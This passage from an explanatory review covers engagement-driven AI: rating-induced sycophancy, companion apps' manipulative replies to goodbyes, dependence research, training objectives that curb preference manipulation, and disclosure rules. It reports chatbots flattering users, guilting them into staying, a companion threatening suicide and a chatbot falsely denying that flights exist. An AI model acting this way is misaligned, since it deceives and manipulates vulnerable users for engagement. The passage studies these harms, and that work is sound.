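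This is the clearest public case of user ratings apparently helping to make a widely used chatbot worse. As in the 2024 experiment, neither user approval nor standard tests revealed the problem beforehand. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no comparison with an update that left out the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. It also did not report that the model had targeted susceptible users. The sycophancy was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days, whereas flattery aimed at 2 per cent of users might have taken much longer to notice.

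### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three sets of chat records.

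The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two people then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it ignored the farewell or made the user feel guilty for leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
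| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion can let people leave politely. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but the users were not real. The figures describe how apps treat new users after a few messages, and the apps may treat long-term users differently.

The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

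| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that it is too soon to go | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

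De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but people who received a plain goodbye stayed for almost no time. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. A system that counted these messages as engagement would reward manipulative replies even when people were trying to leave.

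The participants were paid and had only just started using the chatbot, so the experiment measures a short delay and can't show whether manipulative replies create dependence. The company may also lose users, because in a further experiment such replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

### Training, personas and product design

A clingy reply may come from a persona prompt rather than from training on approval. A persona prompt is a written description of the character the model should play, and either the company or a user can supply it. Product features such as memory, notifications and unlimited chats also affect how people use a companion.

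Training could produce clingy replies without anyone asking for them. Under Chai's 2023 method, a reply that drew two more messages out of someone who had said goodbye would have counted as a success. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. Its system may have changed by 2025, but the result is a reason not to assume that engagement training explains the differences between apps. The characters could also be a cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to random popular characters, and one written as a jealous lover might protest at a goodbye however the company had trained the model.

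Interviews give examples of each influence. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill man from a novel, so the persona is a likely cause of the threat. A second participant's companion sent jealous notifications to her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend. The persona may have supplied the jealousy, but the app's design let the messages reach her when she wasn't using the app.

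Participants also described companions that ended every message with another question. This happened on Replika, ChatGPT and Grok, so a single user's persona prompt can't explain it. Training or the companies' instructions are more likely causes, though the interviews don't show which. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) emphasises design, arguing that chats without natural stopping points encourage longer use and that memory makes people feel understood.

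Researchers can isolate the effect of training by keeping the persona fixed and comparing a model before and after training, as Williams and colleagues did. They can isolate the effect of the persona by changing the prompt and keeping the model fixed. The causes also interact. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its written instructions before it replaced the model, which shows that a prompt can partly counteract training.

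In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 messages from real conversations with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They labelled what users disclosed and how the chatbots replied, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer advice or practical help. Replika more often asked questions and expressed care. The comparison is rough because the Replika and Character.AI users donated their own chats, while the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a four-week study.

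Over those four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When users expressed inner distress, it also became more likely to set boundaries or refer them to outside help, and less likely to challenge what they said. Chu and colleagues worry that users get less of the questioning and disagreement that might help them. But a chatbot trained only to prolong conversations would be unlikely to ask fewer questions or refer people elsewhere. The method describes how a chatbot responds and can't show what its developers trained it to maximise.

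Users may not notice subtle influence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They spotted obvious problems such as intrusive questions, but often mistook flattery for ordinary helpfulness. A few preferred some of the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or entertaining.

### Dependence and benefits

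Estimates of how many people depend on chatbots vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found behaviour linked to emotional over-reliance in 63.2 per cent of 114 chat histories from Replika and Character.AI.

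These figures measure different things. Most people use ChatGPT for other purposes, while Nguyen and colleagues studied companion users who had volunteered their chats. A history counted if it contained a single relevant behaviour, and only 9.8 per cent of users' messages contained one. The researchers found visible signs of harm in about 12 histories (10.5 per cent). They stress that relying on a companion for comfort does not necessarily harm anyone. But a chat history can't reveal harm that the user never mentions.

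It is also unclear how often companions cause their users' problems. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Some teenagers may therefore turn to chatbots to cope with existing problems. Chatbots may still treat vulnerable people worse. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots gave more concerning replies to simulated users with mental health conditions than to healthy ones, and requests expressing dependence were among the riskier kinds.

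Many people describe benefits from companions. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions reduced loneliness. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, paid $40 for a companion that seemed to understand his family problems, and said it helped his mental health. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some valued companions for comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing difficult conversations. Others described emotional dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. People who post about companions may have had unusually good or bad experiences, so the posts can't show which kind is more common.

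In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support, some of them for several months. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. They valued an immediate, non-judgmental listener, and several could not afford therapy. They also worried about dependence and one-sided validation, but many kept using the chatbots because the alternatives seemed worse.

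Whether an AI companion helps someone depends partly on what it replaces. A chatbot that flatters its users a little may help a person who has nobody else to talk to, but leave someone who would otherwise have called a friend worse off. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from relationships with people.

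## Training objectives that remove or limit the incentive

When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their chatbots' training data, the chatbots still learned harmful ways to get approval, because approval was still the training target. Other researchers have tried to change the target, or how training assigns credit for reaching it, so that systems are no longer rewarded for changing their users. Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulations. Tests on real users have involved simpler changes, such as ranking posts by people's survey answers.

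### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

In the 2022 simulation where a long-horizon feed pulled users' preferences towards one spot, Carroll and colleagues also tested a penalty for doing so. They reasoned that designers can't list every harmful change in a person's tastes, but may be able to name a few courses of change that they trust, which the paper calls "safe shifts". The method has three steps:

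1. Forecast how users' preferences would move under a new policy. A model trained on past logs estimates what a user currently prefers, the policy picks items, and the model simulates her choice. That choice joins her history, and the cycle repeats.
2. Choose a baseline to represent a safe course. The researchers used two: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.
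3. Measure the distance between the forecast and the baseline, and subtract it from the policy's score.

The distance is

D = E[ Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, and uₜ and sₜ are her preferences at that step under the new policy and the baseline, respectively. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences, and E is the average over possible outcomes. D is therefore the part of the feed's engagement that exists only because her preferences differ from the baseline.

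In the earlier ten-item example, a user has a 0.4 chance of clicking on outrage at first, and each outrage item she sees raises it. The baseline is her starting preferences. Ten outrage items get 7.0 expected clicks but would get only 4.0 under the baseline, so D is 3.0. Ten calm items get 5.0 either way, so D is zero. If the penalty has weight ν, always showing outrage scores 7.0 − 3.0ν and always showing calm items scores 5.0, so calm items score higher when ν exceeds two-thirds.

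The weight needed also depends on the length of the session. With 100 items, calm wins only if ν exceeds about 0.74, so a weight that engineers tuned on short sessions could fail on long ones. (A weight above 0.75 is enough for any length.)

The choice of baseline matters more, because it can determine whether the same penalty rules out the outrage feed or permits it. Suppose the designers choose a random feed that is half calm and half outrage. That feed would itself increase the user's taste for outrage, and under the resulting preferences, ten outrage items would be worth about 6.1 clicks. D shrinks to about 0.9. Always showing outrage now beats always showing calm items unless ν exceeds about 2.1, and at any weight above 1, a click under her current preferences counts as a loss.

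Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to current engagement and to the value of the chosen items under each of two baselines, users' starting preferences and their preferences under a random feed. With this penalty, the long-horizon policy's engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the chosen items rose from about zero to 6.21 under the starting preferences and from −1.09 to 4.57 under the random-feed preferences.

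Those policies were trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. A penalised policy trained only on the forecasting model did nearly as well, with the three values totalling 15.52 instead of 16.05. But the model overestimated the total for the unpenalised policy trained the same way, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the two policies correctly, but the error was larger for the unpenalised policy, which was the more important one to flag.

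The method also assumes that designers know how preferences turn into choices, and that the logs are varied enough to show how people would react to an unfamiliar policy. People's tastes depend on their beliefs about the world, and capturing that dependence would take much more data. Because no list of safe shifts is complete, the method will also penalize harmless shifts that the list omits.

### Shorter horizons and swapped users

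Designers can make a system myopic without a model of the user. In the ten-item example, myopia is enough to keep the feed calm. But as described in earlier sections, a myopic feed can still change people by accident, and an outer layer of training can bring back the incentive to change them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that shortening a system's planning horizon can remove some harmful incentives and create others. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who values the first at −100 but is converted by it and values each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by showing them. A short horizon encourages clickbait, however, because the click comes immediately and the loss of the user's trust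 comes later. A myopic feed therefore always shows clickbait, which a longer horizon may prevent. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to keep an outer layer of training from rewarding long-term influence. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of a feed on 20 groups of users and regularly replaces the worst versions with copies of the best. Under context swapping, every version moves to a different group after each step. If a version shows outrage that loses clicks now but makes users click more later, the extra clicks go to a rival, the next version to serve that group. For this to work, there must be more groups than steps between comparisons, so that the company compares results before any version returns to a group it has changed.

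In the researchers' repeated game, where cooperating costs points now and earns more later, swapping brought cooperation down almost to the level of simple myopic learners. The main exceptions were small populations that the outer layer compared very often, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. In the simulated news site, swapping did not work well. A later rerun by other researchers suggests that this was because swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate, although at first it slowed learning and so reduced the drift in users' interests. In that simulation, accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which makes their interests drift faster.

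On a real platform, context swapping would also prevent the company from seeing which version wears people out after two months, because no version would stay with the same people for long.

### Removing one path to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but exclude reward that arrives by a particular route from the training objective. They call part of the world "delicate" if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. In the causal diagrams described earlier, a path-specific objective counts only the paths to reward that don't run through those beliefs.

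Training does this by scoring each action as if the delicate part had followed some default course. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long route, or 10 by a short route that a person is blocking. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores every option as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

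Such an agent has no incentive to change the person's preferences or to keep them fixed. For a feed, this is better than a penalty based on starting preferences, because people should be free to change their minds after a good argument with a friend.

In the ten-item example, the method scores outrage as if the user's chance of clicking on it stayed at 0.4. Ten outrage items are then worth 4.0 and ten calm ones 5.0, so the feed stays calm. But if she arrives with a 0.6 chance, ten outrage items are worth 6.0. The feed shows them because they suit her as she is, and her chance still rises to 0.8, even though the method has removed the incentive to raise it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Nobody has a general way to prove that.

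They tested the method in the rerun of Krueger and colleagues' news site described above. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, on the assumption that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. For the default course, they tried frozen interests, interests that drifted by a simple rule, and the interests users would develop with a random feed. All three versions slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Each added less than 15 per cent to training time. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see.

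The method also requires analysts to know in advance which variables affect which. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which supplies much of the underlying theory, acknowledges this and notes that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot isolate the effect that travels along the permitted paths, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. A platform would need a credible model of how its feed changes beliefs, and the experiments on real users are far from providing one.

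### Setting a limit

A penalty on influence still lets a policy influence users if the extra engagement is large enough. A constraint rules out influence beyond a set amount, however much engagement it would bring. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, call for recommendation research to maximise engagement subject to a limit on manipulation. They contribute a way to measure manipulation, which any such limit would need.

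In their simulations, each user rates every item separately before any recommender is involved. A recommender then trains and interacts with the users. The researchers count it as manipulation if users click more but a smaller share of their clicks goes to items they originally favoured. They also measure how far users' ratings have moved.

Algorithms that won more clicks generally manipulated more by these measures. One type gained clicks from how items compared within a list, since people tend to choose an item when they see a similar but worse one alongside it. Algorithms trained on a manipulative recommender's logs also tended to become more manipulative. A company that adds a limit today would therefore still be training on logs from its earlier feeds.

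Suppose we prevent the ten-item feed from shifting the user's chance of clicking on outrage by more than 0.2. It can then show at most two outrage items, for a total of 4.9 expected clicks, which is fewer than it would get by showing only calm items. But a user who starts with a 0.6 chance can move by only 0.2 before reaching the ceiling of 0.8, so the limit doesn't stop the feed from showing her only outrage.

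Limits can also apply to the items a system recommends. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a recommender that, before choosing what to suggest, removes activities with high engagement scores but poor expected welfare. If the welfare threshold is too low, harmful suggestions get through, and if it is too high, there may be nothing left to suggest. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, one threshold between these extremes is best for users. To find it, a platform would need to measure welfare rather than watch time.

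### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. In the ten-item example, opera recordings could replace the outrage items without changing any of the numbers. The penalty, the path-specific objective and the limit would then all steer the user away from opera she might have been delighted to discover.

One proposal is to find out which preferences people want to have. One of its two proponents, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that respected only his present tastes would leave them as they are. People also care how their tastes change, and most would more readily accept a change that came from learning something than the same change engineered by someone else.

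Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether this reflects a real taste, and if it doesn't, the system could treat those viewings as an anomaly.

The system would have to predict the change before it could ask for consent, so this proposal needs the same kind of user model as the penalty. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might also learn to manipulate people's preferences about their preferences, and they leave open how easy that would be. These preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, someone who walks past a burger bar may want a burger but still want to be healthy.

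Users wouldn't accept a consent form before every video, but a recommender could take into account their answers to occasional broad questions, such as the one Carroll and colleagues suggest about next month's use.

### Whose preferences should count

Even with better forecasts and surveys, designers would have to decide which of a person's preferences count when the system can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalised this problem in 2024. Reinforcement learning usually scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function, but they let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can influence. The same action may then be good according to the person's current preferences and bad according to her later ones.

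The paper compares eight possible objectives. The table applies each to the ten-item example, assuming that the user would see a calm feed if the system did nothing.

| What the system maximises | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by the person's preferences at each moment | Outrage | Often rewards influence |
| Reward by her final preferences | Outrage | Ignores every earlier objection |
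| Reward by her initial preferences | Calm | Can lock her into tastes she would outgrow |
| Reward by the preferences she would have had without the system | Calm | Can't improve on that course |
| Reward at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Calm | May leave the system little to do |
| Only the next reward | Calm | Can still influence her, and is less capable |
| Reward by one privileged set of preferences | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick it |
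| Only what all her possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Calm | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The calm feed wins in most rows because it is an acceptable default in this simple example. The weaknesses appear in other cases. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, a system that maximises reward by his initial preferences will feed him more of them and pull him back if he begins to doubt. In another case, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

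A long-horizon feed trained on clicks roughly maximises the first objective. The paper proves that, in a simplified model where a user's preferences can change once and never change back, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the average reward is higher afterwards. In the ten-item example, outrage earns 0.8 clicks per item once the user has changed and calm earns 0.5. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second objective, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

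Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. They don't prove that no better objective exists, though they suspect there is no straightforward one. They point out that people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. An AI system may likewise be able to make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect rule.

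### Ranking by what users say they value

Platforms can do better than ranking by clicks without solving that problem. Meta, for example, surveys people about how well a Reels video matches their interests, as described in the first section. Since few people answer surveys, a model predicts everyone else's answers, and the ranking modestly boosts videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, Meta found that low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and engagement rose.

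In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They compared the answers with those from separate samples, who were asked either whether the video matched their interests or whether it was worth their time. The surveys ran in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each question.

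Without any survey answers, a model could predict whether someone would come back the next day with 78 per cent accuracy. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent. The other two answers made no significant difference.

The researchers then trained a model to predict who would say they were likely to return. In the live ranking, videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost, and those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to the shortfall. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent. The 2025 paper presented the method as a way to capture long-term value. In the version published in May, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe the outcome as "short-horizon retention", which is all that a next-day measure and a two-week test can support.

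Showing people fewer unwanted videos is an improvement, but the researchers judged the survey questions by how well they predicted a return visit. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time was useless by that test, though it seems closer to asking whether the viewer benefited. A company that picks its questions this way may predict engagement better without measuring welfare any better, since someone who can't stop watching could truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back.

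Survey-based ranking also leaves an incentive to change users. As with YouTube's satisfaction measure, a long-horizon policy trained on survey scores could raise those scores by making people easier to satisfy.

### Ranking for approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 40 per cent of left-wing users and 2 per cent of right-wing users would like post A, while 18 and 16 per cent would like post B. If the groups are the same size, A gets more likes overall (21 per cent against 17), so ranking by engagement puts A first. A simple bridging rule might score each post by the percentage of likes in the group that likes it less, which would put B first (16 per cent against 2).

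Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings. The one closest to this idea showed political posts likely to interest both sides. Two others promoted constructive posts, which is "bridging" in a looser sense. Of those two, only the one that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect on polarisation by itself. But the two did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that the demotion caused the effect.

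The average reduction in polarisation across all five rankings was small, equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced that platforms can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. The times reported earlier support this on X but not on Facebook or Reddit, except for the ranking that looked for appeal to both parties, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two. Users reported slightly worse experiences mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic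 ones did not significantly worsen users' experiences, so it has the best record of the five.

Stray and colleagues expect a bridging feed to have larger effects if a platform adopted it for everyone, because creators would have a reason to make less divisive posts. The platform would also be deliberately shaping how millions of people feel about politics. The researchers acknowledge that this raises serious ethical questions, and say they want to make conflict more constructive, not to enforce agreement.

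### Who chooses the baseline, and who bears the cost

Under a safe-shifts penalty, the choice of baseline largely determines what counts as manipulation, and a company could choose one that favours it without falsifying anything. If it starts measuring today, the baseline for someone who has used its app for five years already includes any changes the app has made to her preferences. Her preferences from her first week would be less influenced by the app, but few adults would want a feed to hold them to what they liked five years ago.

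Users could make some of these choices themselves. *Long Term User Value* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that platforms could use other users' responses to predict the answers of people who haven't stated their preferences or answered surveys. It also proposes that small groups of users deliberate at length about what a recommender should aim for, and that the platform apply their conclusions to everyone. Such a group could decide that a growing taste for opera is fine and a growing taste for outrage is not, a judgement no distance formula can make. The group might still overlook a small minority whom the feed harms. The institute treats widespread regret as a sign that a design is failing users, and a platform could also check for regret within smaller groups.

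Companies readily adopt changes that also raise engagement, as Meta's survey model did. Pinterest staff, quoted in MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets*, say they use other signals because optimising purely for engagement can surface clickbait or even harmful content. Some changes reduce engagement only temporarily. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell but recovered within three months. A company has to wait to see such a recovery. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends exempting some users from design changes for at least 12 months and comparing them with everyone else.

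Staff may not be able to wait that long. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, companies often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement, so a team that launches a safer ranking can appear to have failed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that Jason Burton, who led an experiment on less divisive feeds, also expects platforms to hesitate if a new algorithm threatens their business model.

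Some safeguards would probably reduce revenue permanently. A feed that helped users avoid all the overuse that Allcott and colleagues estimated would permanently lose about 31 per cent of their time. That is far more than the 5 per cent that TikTok's managers were prepared to give up among minors and "excessive users".

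## Disclosure, user control and outside audits

A company has little reason to adopt a safer training objective if doing so would reduce its revenue. Other safeguards keep the objective unchanged and give people outside the company more information or more choice. Users may get an explanation, a setting or a warning, while researchers and regulators may get data. These measures help only if they reach someone who can act on them and whose actions change what the system does or how people use it.

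### Explanations and feeds without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires platforms with over 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour. Under Article 27(3), the control for switching feeds must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the content appears.

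The explanations reveal little about manipulation. In the first section's example, changing the value of a like reversed the order of two videos, but a list of criteria could include watch time and likes in both cases. A viewer who read the list wouldn't learn what the system had inferred about her, or that it ranked distressing videos higher for her after eleven at night.

Switching to a feed without profiling doesn't always improve what people see. On TikTok, the For You feed then fills with the most popular videos, which Sitra, a Finnish public fund, calls "pretty useless". On YouTube, users have to turn off their watch history to get a feed without profiling, according to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026). EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, alleges that the account setup screens never mention this option. It has asked the Belgian regulator to act.

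Platforms can also make the choice hard to keep. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes a case that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought against Meta in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram returned users to a profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October an Amsterdam court found that this breached Articles 27(3) and 38 and led to "choice fatigue", and ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices. Meta argued that the order should lapse after that month's election and that the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them about three months later.

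The order is a preliminary injunction, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Because the order covers only the Netherlands, Meta could compare Dutch users with those in neighbouring countries to see whether a lasting choice leads more people to leave the profiled feed.

### How many people switch

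It is unclear how many people use these feeds. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was seeking outside experts to help it find out, among other things, how often users switch.

Surveys differ widely on how many people want feeds without profiling. In preliminary results from a survey of 6,300 people in six countries, 19.3 per cent of users preferred a feed without profiling. In a poll published by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, 61 per cent of EU citizens wanted profiling-based feeds turned off. The poll question seems to have been about a rule for all companies and the survey question about people's own feeds, which may explain part of the gap. Both figures measure stated preferences rather than behaviour.

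Figures for a related control suggest that actual use could be much lower. Chapman and Steinberg quote TikTok as saying that about 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. That is roughly 1.5 per cent of the later EU total given in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The number doesn't show whether the filters worked, or whether other users didn't want them or had never found them.

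Low use may partly reflect how platforms present a choice. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice* reports a randomised trial on a simulated platform, where people chose between all types of content and less sensitive content. When neither option was preselected, 24 per cent chose less sensitive content. The share fell to 15 per cent when "all content types" was the default and rose to 29 per cent when the page briefly explained what "sensitive" meant. People could change their choice after browsing, but those steered towards all content by the default switched no more often than the others.

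### A dashboard for a chatbot's estimate of its user

A more specific form of disclosure would show people what a system has inferred about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user correct them.

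The estimates come from the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. The method works as follows:

1. Language models wrote thousands of conversations between a chatbot and invented users with known attributes.
2. After each conversation, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded 5,120 activations at its last word.
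3. For each category, such as "older adult", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the user belongs to it.

The probe calculates

p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + …)

Here each x is an activation, each θ is a weight the probe has learned, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 2 and 1, and weights of 1.5 and −1, the sum would be 2 and p would be 0.88. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on invented conversations they had not been trained on.

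To let users correct an estimate, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's latest message, which the model uses to write its reply. When a user sets her education to "college", the software adds a multiple of the matching probe's weights to the activations, which pushes the model towards treating her as a graduate. To test this, the researchers generated pairs of replies under opposite settings. GPT-4 could match the replies to the settings for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, so the internal estimate affects what the chatbot writes. For example, when the researchers set a user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped suggesting direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none.

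Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Nearly half the participants used the dashboard to uncover biased replies. One man who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got eight days after he set his status towards low. A woman got better answers by setting her gender to male.

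Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimates, but most wanted access to them. One said of the estimate, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". The participants were few and highly educated, and the study didn't follow them into everyday use. A dashboard also covers only the traits somebody has trained a probe to find, so one showing these four traits would not reveal that a chatbot had learned to single out gullible users.

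Later studies suggest that such displays improve understanding more reliably than they change behaviour. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gave people designing chatbot companions a preview of the personality their instructions would produce. Without it, they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The preview did not change their designs as the researchers had expected. It did increase their trust, but greater trust is useful only if the system deserves it.

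*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display of a chatbot's internal tendencies on 246 people. Without the display, people's judgements of the chatbot's behaviour after talking to it were less accurate than their predictions beforehand. Judgements were 0.36 standard deviations more accurate with a display than without one, and a display that updated throughout the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

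### Buttons, resets, time limits and reminders

TikTok users can mark a video as "Not Interested", but the button is in the sharing menu or appears after a long press. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues tested the button with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). Each account first went through 200 items in its feed, watching videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. The researchers then made copies of each account with the same history. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". Skipping and using the button both reduced the amount of content on the topic, and the button was usually more effective.

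For a final 200 videos, some of the copies stopped objecting and watched videos on the topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled up with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. The researchers call this a relapse, but it isn't clearly a fault, because a person who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them. However, someone trying to avoid dieting videos could leave the same signals after giving in one evening, and the feed would respond as if she had changed her mind.

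People also improvise their own controls. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users described watching videos to the end on purpose, or staying away from an app to let its recommendations "cool down". Some talked loudly about a topic, hoping the app would pick it up.

Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's option to refresh the whole feed. A reset could remove a false or outdated profile at once, which no other single button does. But the system would start learning again with the next video, and the relapses suggest that people who returned to their old habits could get the old feed back.

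Time limits have the best evidence of changing users' behaviour, from Allcott and colleagues' experiment and TikTok's own tests, even though they tell users almost nothing new. But few TikTok users switched on the optional tools. Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal TikTok document that says minors have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively", which is a reason not to rely on tools that depend on self-regulation.

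Reminders that a chatbot is not human have a different weakness, which is that many people who depend on companion chatbots already know this. The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed knew that their partners were software. A reminder might still interrupt a long session, as a suggested break would, or it might hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to. A useful test would therefore measure later use and loneliness as well as whether people noticed the message. Telling users whether the company trains the chatbot on their approval would be more informative.

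### Three kinds of audit

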